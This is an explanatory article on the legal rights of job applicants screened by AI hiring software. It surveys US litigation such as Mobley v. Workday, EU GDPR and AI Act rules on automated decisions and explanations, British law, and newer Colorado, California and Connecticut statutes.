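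Workday's best argument is that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If applicants did equally badly where the AI was off, the rejections alone do not show that the AI caused them. A proper test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at both groups of employers, allowing for differences in jobs and qualifications. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it.

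This is a serious weakness in the plaintiffs' case, but the applicants do not hold the missing evidence. Workday confirmed in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an individual's match result. Lin also thought then that graduation years could often stand in for age. With those records, the parties could at least establish who was scored. They could have avoided most of this argument if a law had required employers to tell applicants at the time that they were being scored.

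Some of the gap may be the fault of the plaintiffs' lawyers. Lin wrote in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not demanded records from any of them, and had apparently left whole batches of documents unopened for months. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the lawyers disputed the criticism and said they were in serious discussions about bringing others into the case, including the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the advocacy group for older Americans.

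Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, the people who joined will have to pursue their age claims individually, which few could afford.

### What it costs to sue

Mobley's side paid a $402 filing fee to start the case, and two of his lawyers from outside California each paid $317 to ask to appear in the court. It costs much more to read the documents, obtain records from employers, question witnesses and pay experts to analyse millions of applications, which is the work Lin accused them of neglecting. No individual applicant could sensibly spend that much over one lost job, so these suits depend on lawyers who expect to recover their costs from a large group's damages or on organisations willing to pay.

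These lawsuits also take years. The hearing in March 2027 will come four years after Mobley sued, and it will decide who may sue together rather than whether the software discriminates. Applicants in Illinois spent almost as long on *Deyerler v. HireVue* and ended without a decision on their main claims. Experts cited by Reuters say there are few such cases because many applicants do not know that an employer used AI and because suing over new technology is complicated.

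Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Applicants can still sue, but they can no longer expect those agencies to investigate disparate-impact claims, which makes private suits more important.

### A deaf employee who asked for captions

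Disability law, unlike the FCRA or a disparate impact claim, can give a person a right to a different process before the decision. The ACLU and other lawyers relied on it in March 2025 in a complaint they filed with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency against HireVue and Intuit, a maker of tax software. Their client, whom they called D.K., is a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and applied for promotion to a seasonal manager's job.

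According to the complaint, Intuit required the complainant to take a video interview on HireVue's platform and refused her request for captions typed by a human. It later rejected her, with feedback advising her to practise "active listening". Her lawyers alleged that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for some speakers of Indigenous dialects of English. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI assessment in the interview. No public finding appears to have resolved the dispute.

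The legal claim over the captions does not depend on who is right about the AI. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires an employer to make reasonable accommodations for an applicant's known disability unless that would cause undue hardship. An employer can turn down a request for an alternative under Local Law 144, but the disability law requires it to offer something that works or justify its refusal. Captions would help a deaf applicant follow the questions. If software also scored her speech badly, captions would not be enough, and she would have a good argument for a human assessment from the outset.

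This right covers only people with disabilities, and only for the barrier that the disability creates, so it does not help someone who objects to AI on principle. An applicant normally has to ask, so she needs to know before the interview what the software will measure. Complaining to the EEOC is free and does not require a lawyer, but she must usually do so within 180 or 300 days of the decision, depending on the state, before she can sue under the act. It may be too late if she learns a year afterward that software scored her voice.

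## European rules that distrust consent and give a right to contest

A rejected applicant in the European Union can ask an employer for her score without suing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, including any profile it has generated. The organisation normally has a month to reply. The GDPR also leaves employers little room to rely on consent, restricts decisions that software makes alone, and lets people contest those decisions.

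### Why an employer can rarely rely on consent

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis to use anyone's personal data, and consent is one of six. Article 7 lets people withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. It also requires anyone judging whether consent was free to pay close attention to whether a contract depended on consent to data use that the contract does not need. An employer that considers only people who accept an AI interview would struggle to pass that test unless it could show that it needs the interview.

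Recital 43, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. It gives public authorities as its example and does not mention employers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied the same reasoning to work in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It considered employees unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing or risking harm, and saw consent as problematic for both current and future employees.

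Applicants, like employees, can be under pressure to consent, even though they do not yet depend on the employer for a wage. As the Illinois example showed, a job seeker who refuses every AI interview can lose much of her chance of an offer.

The EDPB allowed for exceptions. In its example, a film crew wants to record part of an office, and employees who do not want to appear can work at equivalent desks elsewhere in the building. They are not penalized for refusing, so those who agree do so freely. In hiring, the equivalent is the penalty-free alternative that the ICO described.

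Most employers therefore have good reason to choose another legal basis. One covers steps taken at the applicant's request before a contract, such as reading the CV she sent. Another covers the employer's legitimate interests, unless the applicant's own interests or rights outweigh them. Neither requires her consent, but the employer has to justify the screening. If the employer relies on legitimate interests, she can object, and it must then show compelling grounds for continuing.

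### When software makes the decision

An employer cannot rely on legitimate interests alone if software makes the decision by itself. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them similarly significantly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an employer must comply even if no applicant invokes it. Losing the chance of a job counts as a similarly significant effect, since the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

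The prohibition has three exceptions. An employer may let software decide if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

The third exception again depends on whether applicants can choose freely, so an employer is more likely to use the first. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need software to remove unsuitable ones. At two minutes each, a recruiter would need 333 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work, to review 10,000 applications. An employer with 80 applications would need less than three hours, so it would find it much harder to argue that it needs software to reject people.

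Whichever exception the employer uses, the applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. She keeps these rights even if she consents. Illinois's video interview law, by contrast, gives an applicant who consents no way to challenge the score.

The employer also has to give her notice when it collects her data. In the notice, it must state that software will make the decision, explain the logic in a meaningful way and describe the likely consequences for her. These extra details are compulsory only for decisions under Article 22, so the employer may not have to include them if a human took part in the decision.

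### A credit score that counted as a decision

The SCHUFA case (*OQ v Land Hessen*) is named after a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the companies buying its scores made the actual decisions.

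If the CJEU had accepted this argument, nobody would have had to explain OQ's score. SCHUFA could have said that it had made no decision, and the lender generally would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score. The court avoided that result by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. SCHUFA's scoring therefore stays within Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

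Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. Someone who wants to use the ruling against an employer needs a similar finding about how its recruiters use scores.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter opens only the top 50 applications. The software has decided the outcome for the other 950 people, because no human has looked at their applications. Article 22 would very probably have covered those 950 people even before the SCHUFA ruling. The ruling matters more if the recruiter sees all 1,000 applications with their scores and makes the final choice.

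In that case, a high rejection rate among low scorers can be misleading. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 get a low score and the employer interviews 50 people.

| | Low scorers interviewed | High scorers interviewed | Share of low scorers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter ignores the scores | 40 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 95% |
| The recruiter follows the scores closely | 4 of 800 | 46 of 200 | 99.5% |

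The employer rejects almost every low scorer either way, because most applicants for a popular job fail. A better test is to compare low scorers with high scorers. In the first row, both groups have a 5% chance of an interview. In the second, high scorers have a 23% chance and low scorers 0.5%. Even this gap could arise because the recruiter independently agreed with the software. Records of which applications the recruiter opened, and for how long, would be useful evidence, but applicants do not have them.

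Hiring software also differs from credit scoring in who is responsible for it. SCHUFA compiled its scores for its own business, but many vendors process applications on an employer's instructions. The employer then generally remains responsible for both the score and the decision, and would have to get the explanation from the vendor. A vendor that builds its own profiles of applicants, as the plaintiffs allege Eightfold does, looks more like SCHUFA and might owe applicants an explanation directly.

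### What explanation an applicant is owed

In the case behind the second ruling, an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The agency went to court, arguing that it could withhold further information to protect trade secrets.

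Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score. The score suggested she had very good credit, so it could not explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the explanation was inadequate, and the ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then refused to act because it considered the explanation sufficient.

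CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information it gave her.

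In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this right, because most people could not understand them. The company must provide an explanation even if its software is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

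If an applicant scored 5.5 and the threshold was 6, an adequate answer might be that the software credited her with three years' experience and that five would have raised her score to 6.3. She can contest the decision if she actually has eight years' experience, because she has found an error. If three is correct, she knows what to change but has no obvious reason to think that the decision was wrong. The answer must also describe what the software really does. An employer could not honestly promise her 6.3 if its platform gives the same CV anything from 5.5 to 7.23, as Talenteria did in Privacy International's test.

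The CJEU held that a company claiming that requested information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant can see. The court also held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. The draft notice rules that Illinois withdrew in 2026 would have protected trade secrets without such an independent check.

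An applicant can use this right only if the decision falls under Article 22. If a recruiter really weighed the score against other evidence, the employer may not have to explain the logic behind the score to the applicant. She can still ask for the score and the data used to produce it, because the right to a copy of personal data does not depend on who made the decision.

### How the rights work in practice

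There appear to be no official figures on how many applicants ask for a human review or contest an automated rejection. Court rulings are scarce, which suggests that few disputes get that far. According to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, the SCHUFA judgment was the court's first on the scope of that article. It came more than five years after the GDPR took effect, and an EU directive had contained a similar rule since 1995. The ICO found that British employers told people very little about automated decisions, so many applicants probably never learn that they have the right.

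People who use their rights may wait years, and a job they applied for would have gone to someone else long before the case ended. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU answered in December 2023. CK won a final decision in 2019, but more than five years later judges were still explaining what it required. Neither ruling ended the dispute. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the court interprets EU law and national courts decide the case.

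Workers have had more success than applicants. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes cases that drivers brought in the Netherlands against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Six Uber drivers wanted to know how Uber's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

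Another case concerned what counts as human involvement. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and it argued that its staff had taken part in the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

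The same questions can show when a recruiter is merely approving a list. If one person confirms 300 rejections in an hour, each averages 12 seconds, which is too little time to read a CV. The 2018 guidelines also require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and warn employers against token involvement.

Perhaps more important for applicants, the court expected Uber to prove that its staff had played a real part. The GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the plaintiffs may lose their collective action partly because they cannot show which applicants the software scored.

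The drivers could also compare experiences with colleagues. Most applicants lack this advantage because they have had no contact with the other people the software rejected.

### The AI Act's duties for hiring software

The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills some of the gaps in the GDPR. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which imposes duties on the vendor and the employer.

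Under Article 26, an employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, so the duty applies even when a recruiter makes the final decision. The Act does not require this notice to list the criteria. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, and must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

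Article 86 adds a right to an explanation after the decision. It applies if the employer relied on the system's output and the decision significantly affected a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so an applicant might get an explanation even if a recruiter's involvement defeats her claim under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act does not itself give her a right to contest the decision.

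The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. Employers cannot get around it by getting applicants' consent, so applicants do not have to risk the job by refusing. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it apparently does not cover software that looks for excitement in a written transcript. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that predicts personality from a voice, because personality is not the same as emotion.

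### What the digital omnibus changed

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the digital omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply to hiring software from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement covers employment systems.

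The delay covers the employer's duty to inform applicants but does not expressly mention the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter. That right has formally applied since August 2026, but an applicant probably cannot use it yet, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

A transitional rule makes this more likely. The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) An applicant rejected in 2029 by a private employer's old screening system might therefore have no right to notice or an explanation under the Act. Vendors will have a reason to argue that their systems haven't changed significantly, though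 this may be hard for those that release new versions every month, as Talenteria says it does.

The ban on inferring emotions has applied since February 2025, and the transitional rule does not exempt older systems from it. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments did not suspend the Act's existing prohibitions.

In November 2025, the European Commission presented a separate proposal, also called the digital omnibus, to amend the GDPR. At present, an applicant can argue that an automated decision was not necessary for a contract because a human could have made it equally well. According to Turki, that argument would no longer be enough to defeat the employer's case under the Commission's text. The employer with 80 applications could then argue that automated rejection was necessary even though a recruiter could have read them all in an afternoon.

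The Commission's proposal would also give employers more grounds to resist requests for personal data, for example if a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. Many rejected applicants would want their data for that purpose. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims, including those against Uber and Ola, and concluded that similar claims would become harder to win. Their study is a legal argument by an institute with a clear interest in workers' rights, and courts might read the new wording more narrowly.

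EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the change to the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. Some governments seem to have shared its doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which was still discussing the proposal in mid-November. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged for now.

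| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on consent | In force |
| GDPR rights to an explanation, human intervention and contest for automated decisions | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| AI Act ban on inferring emotions at work | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act duty to tell applicants about high-risk software | Starts in December 2027, with an exemption for many older systems |
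| AI Act right to an explanation | Formally in force, but probably not yet usable for hiring |

### The cost of human review

Businesses object that these rules are expensive and slow. The Commission estimates that its wider simplification package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though the estimate does not show how much would come from changing the rules on automated decisions. The employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, complained that the Council was retreating from simplification. The AI Act was postponed because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late, which made compliance harder than the European Parliament and Council had expected.

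The time a single employer spends reviewing contested decisions depends on how many people contest them, and the right to contest is practical mainly because few people use it. Suppose the British company with 10,000 applications for 100 places lets software reject 9,900 people. If 2% of them ask for a human review and each review takes half an hour, the company spends 99 hours on reviews, less than a third of the 333 hours it would need to read every application for two minutes. If 20% ask, it spends 990 hours, about three times as long as it would have needed to read every application at the start.

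Delay is harder to avoid. If the company fills its places before it finishes the reviews, an applicant can win a review and still not get a job. If it waits, the other applicants have to wait, and some of the best may accept other offers. The GDPR does not expressly require an employer to keep a place open for someone who contests a rejection.

### Britain's looser rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22's general prohibition on automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards. An employer can now rely on its legitimate interests to let software reject applicants, without obtaining explicit consent or showing that automation is necessary for a contract. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

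British employers that make a fully automated decision about an applicant must still give the applicant information about it, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. A decision counts as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so using a token reviewer should not exempt an employer from these duties.

Applicants in Britain mainly lose an earlier protection. An EU employer with 80 applications has to justify letting software decide at all, while a British employer can automate the rejections and wait for complaints.

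## Newer state laws in Colorado, California and Connecticut

American states have begun to borrow from the European approach, though their lawmakers have cut back several of the rights they first proposed. Colorado promised the most. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that made a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether to hire her, or was a substantial factor in making it. Employers would have had to tell applicants that they used such a system. After a rejection, they would also have owed the applicant:

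- the principal reasons for the decision, including how the AI had contributed to it
- a chance to correct inaccurate personal data
- an appeal, with human review if technically feasible

These rights depend on one another. In the earlier example, software credits an applicant with three years' experience when she has eight. The reasons help her find the mistake, and the appeal lets a person who can change the decision review the corrected record. Without the appeal, she still wouldn't get an interview after her file was corrected.

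### Two years of bargaining in Colorado

Applicants never got to rely on Colorado's 2024 act. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Forman, Glasser and Shah (2024) in *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, by the software trade association SIIA, notes that legislators had already removed a section on general-purpose AI models to address objections.

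The software companies' trade group BSA (2024) proposed a much narrower law, covering only systems that a company had specifically designed, or substantially modified, to make consequential decisions. That would probably have excluded a recruiter who pasted CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asked it for a ranking. Software sold to advise recruiters might have been excluded too, because BSA left out systems that are only a substantial factor in a decision.

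The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026 (Plural Policy, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), but legislators postponed it to 30 June. The AI company xAI challenged the act in court. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

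Most of the new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the old one apparently remained law for the second half of 2026. This made little practical difference, because Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had confirmed that he would not enforce it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new act.

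### Which of Colorado's rights survived

All four rights survive in some form, but the legislature weakened the three that matter after a rejection.

| Right | 2024 act | 2026 act, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The employer tells applicants that it uses the AI | Much the same, and a prominent public notice near the application is enough |
| Reasons | The principal reasons for the decision | A description of the decision and the software's role in it, within 30 days |
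| Correction | Inaccurate personal data | Inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The loss of the principal reasons is probably the most serious change. An employer could write that it decided not to interview the applicant, that software ranked her application, and that a recruiter considered the ranking. This describes the decision and the software's role without telling her why she ranked low. The attorney general must adopt rules on these statements by 1 January 2027 and could require more detail. However, the employer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant it is doing so.

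An applicant who asks for more information can get the names of the software and its vendor, the version number, and the types and sources of personal data the software used, if the vendor has given the employer these details. The version number is useful when a vendor changes its scoring every month. But the applicant may learn only that the software used her "employment history", not that it recorded three years of work instead of eight.

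A job applicant needs a copy of her data to find an error in it. Colorado's new act refers her to the state's general privacy law, which normally excludes job applicants. The act expressly lifts that exclusion for requests to correct data, but not for requests to see it. An employer could therefore argue that it doesn't have to show her the data, even though she has the right to correct it. Legislators almost certainly did not want that result, and the attorney general's rules may prevent it.

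Under the act's definition of human review, the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. Rereading the CV would presumably count as considering the primary evidence, but looking at the score again would not.

An employer can try to avoid a review by arguing that it is not commercially reasonable, a phrase the act does not define. The test in the 2024 act was whether a review was technically feasible, which it almost always is, since someone can read a CV. Under the new test, cost matters, and it rises with the number of people who ask for a review. A company could more easily call 2,000 reviews unreasonable than 200, so the right to a review may be weakest where the most people want to use it.

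The scope of Colorado's new act is considerably better for applicants than that of New York City's Local Law 144. The act applies if the software's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The New York law apparently does not cover an employer that gives an AI score one third of the weight, but Colorado's would if the score turned a pass into a rejection. An employer also cannot avoid Colorado's act by adding a recruiter at the end of the process.

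Employers may come to rely on the act's exemption for software that only summarises or organises information for a human and produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A summary that leaves out an applicant's main qualification could hurt her as much as a low score, but she would receive no notice of it.

### California's right to opt out

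California's rules come from its privacy regulator rather than its legislature. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, including decisions about hiring. The rules do not bind government bodies or many non-profits.

California's rules on automated decision-making apply only if software replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They do not apply to an employer if a recruiter knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Merely approving a list of rejections is not enough human involvement, much as under Article 22 of the GDPR.

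The California Privacy Protection Agency's draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered software that substantially facilitates a human decision. Business groups objected, including the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions (CalChamber, 2025). The final definition leaves out software that only helps a human decide. Some businesses still found it too broad, and the agency replied that it was concentrating on the riskier uses, those without human involvement. But a recruiter who considers a score carefully can still be misled by it, and the applicant then has no rights under this part of the rules.

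Where the rules do apply, an applicant must get a notice before the employer collects the data it plans to process. It has to explain in plain language:

- the specific decision for which the employer will use the software
- how the software processes personal information, and which categories affect the output
- what kind of output it produces, and how the employer uses it
- how to opt out, and how the employer would then decide
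- how to ask for information about the software's use

This notice is more useful than those Illinois and New York City require, because an applicant can see whether the score is the only factor in the decision. The right to opt out is also stronger than New York's right to request an alternative. If an applicant opts out before the software processes her application, the employer must not use it on her or retaliate. Opting out has to be easy, so the employer could not demand a written reason and then telephone her, as the British employer in the ICO's example did.

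However, employers can avoid offering this opt-out in two ways. One is to let applicants appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider whatever the applicant submits, so an applicant could point out that she has eight years' experience. This would be a fair exchange for many applicants, who care more about being wrongly rejected than about being evaluated by software.

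The other exception is specific to hiring and admissions. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the software solely to assess the applicant's ability to do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Because an employer needs only one exception, an employer that meets these conditions owes the applicant neither an opt-out nor an appeal. Vendors sell most screening software for this purpose, so the exception could easily leave few applicants with a right to opt out.

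An earlier version would have required the employer to evaluate the software and put safeguards in place before relying on this exception, according to a presentation by the California Privacy Protection Agency. The final condition is stricter in one respect, because the software must work, and an employer cannot rely on a favourable evaluation that turns out to be wrong. But an employer that has done little testing can also claim the exception and wait for a challenge, and an applicant has no practical way to show that a screener doesn't work.

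The word "solely" may limit the exception. Software that predicts whether an applicant would accept an offer, or how soon she might leave, measures something other than her ability to do the job. The lawsuit against Eightfold describes a match score that partly reflects how likely a person is to join that kind of company. An employer using such a score might have to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

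### What Californians can find out after a rejection

An applicant can ask the employer how it used the software on her, whichever exception it claims. The employer must explain the logic well enough for her to understand how the software turned her information into an output. The explanation may include her score and the parameters behind it. The employer must also tell her how it used the output and what else it considered, and a good answer would reveal the missing five years.

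The employer can leave out trade secrets, and the rules don't require a regulator or court to check the trade secret claim first. An unhelpful employer could therefore send a vague answer and leave the applicant to complain. The EU's highest court does require such a check when a company cites trade secrets to refuse an explanation.

An applicant can separately ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information under California's privacy act. According to guidance from the California Privacy Protection Agency, the business must then either tell her who supplied the error or tell that source to correct it. This could help an applicant whose incorrect record would otherwise reach other employers. But the correction does not require an employer that claimed the hiring exception to reconsider her.

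The rules also require employers to assess the software's risks before using it. The assessment must cover the software's logic and limitations, and whether the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits. The agency's list of possible harms includes requiring people to consent when they cannot do so freely. As an example of a business that needs an assessment, the agency describes one that records job interviews and uses emotion-recognition software to make the hiring decisions. The EU bans this practice instead of requiring an assessment.

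The public will not see these reports, but they could still reduce the uncertainty that the New York researchers called null compliance. By 1 April 2028, businesses must tell the agency how many assessments they carried out for each kind of activity, including automated significant decisions. The agency will then know which companies report making such decisions, and it can demand a full report within 30 days. For software in use before the rules took effect, businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment, a year after applicants should start receiving notices.

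### The "No Robo Bosses" bill

California's legislature approved the stronger worker rights that unions wanted, but only for people who already have a job. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 7, in 2025, objecting to its "overly broad restrictions". It would have required written notice to applicants as well as employees, according to Ogletree Deakins. The 2026 version, SB 947, left out the advance notice requirement, which Newsom had criticised as too burdensome (Fisher Phillips, 2026).

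Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on software, a human must corroborate the decision using the data behind the software's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or the employee's work. If the reviewer finds the output wrong or cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the employee written notice with the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of her own data that the software used.

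An earlier version of the bill let workers sue for damages and entitled them to a copy of the last 12 months of their data, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Legislators also removed the right to sue and replaced the copy with a description of the data.

Labour argued for the bill on the grounds that employers should not let a machine end someone's employment without a person checking the facts. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said human oversight would prevent abuses (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026)). *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) gives an example of what worries workers. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for Kaiser Permanente, has a hoarse voice, which caused her trouble with software that scored her empathy. A manager who knew her would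 presumably allow for her hoarseness.

Unions also used their political leverage, telling Newsom, who is expected to run for president, that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support. He signed seven. Job applicants have no comparable organisation, which may partly explain why notice to applicants was dropped while the protection against dismissal was kept. SB 947 would not help Pillion if she applied for a job elsewhere and software marked down her voice.

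An employer that complies with SB 947's notice rules doesn't have to follow substantially similar notice rules in other state laws. The legislature made an exception for the privacy agency's regulations, so complying with SB 947 doesn't excuse employers from telling applicants about automated hiring decisions under those regulations.

### Connecticut and the same rejected applicant

Connecticut's SB 5 of 2026 is closer to a simple notice law. It requires employers to make disclosures, but legislators dropped the opt-out notice and the statement of reasons in earlier versions. Losing the opt-out notice may matter little to applicants if employers could have avoided the opt-out as easily as they can in California. Losing the statement of reasons matters more, because a rejected applicant needs it to discover that the software made a mistake.

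Suppose the applicant with eight years' experience applies to companies in Denver, San Francisco and Hartford in the autumn of 2027. Each uses a screener that records only three of those years and scores her 5.5 out of 10, below the threshold of 6. In Hartford, she can learn about the software from the employer's disclosure, but SB 5 does not entitle her to an explanation of why she failed. Her position in San Francisco depends on whether a recruiter really took part in the decision.

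| | Colorado | California, software decides | California, recruiter really decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice that the employer uses the software | Notice of how the software works and how the employer uses its output | No notice under the automated decision rules |
| After rejection, without asking | The software's role, within 30 days | Nothing further | Nothing further |
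| If she asks | The software's name, version and vendor, and the kinds of data it used | How the software processed her data, possibly with her score | The personal information the company holds on her |
| Can she correct "three years"? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must a human reconsider? | If commercially reasonable | Only if the employer relies on the appeal exception | No |

In Denver, she learns without asking that software played a part, and she may get a new decision, but she could struggle to find out what to correct. In San Francisco, she can probably find the error if software made the decision, but the employer may refuse to reconsider the decision. She would do best with California's explanation and Colorado's review, but neither state guarantees both.

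An employer in Colorado can wait 30 days before telling an applicant about the software's role, and by then it may have hired someone else. The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes employers wait while an applicant checks a background report, but none of the three states' laws requires this for a software-generated score.

### Who can enforce the new rights

An applicant cannot sue an employer for breaking Colorado's new notice and review rules. Only the attorney general can enforce them. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must first give the employer 60 days to fix it, unless the employer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that sent no notices might avoid a penalty by starting to send them, though this probably would not help people it rejected months earlier. The requirement to offer this grace period expires in 2030.

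The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. That person would be responsible for lenders, landlords, insurers and schools as well as employers. New York City's experience shows that an agency finds little if it waits for complaints about software people cannot see, but two extra days of staff time a week will not allow many investigations.

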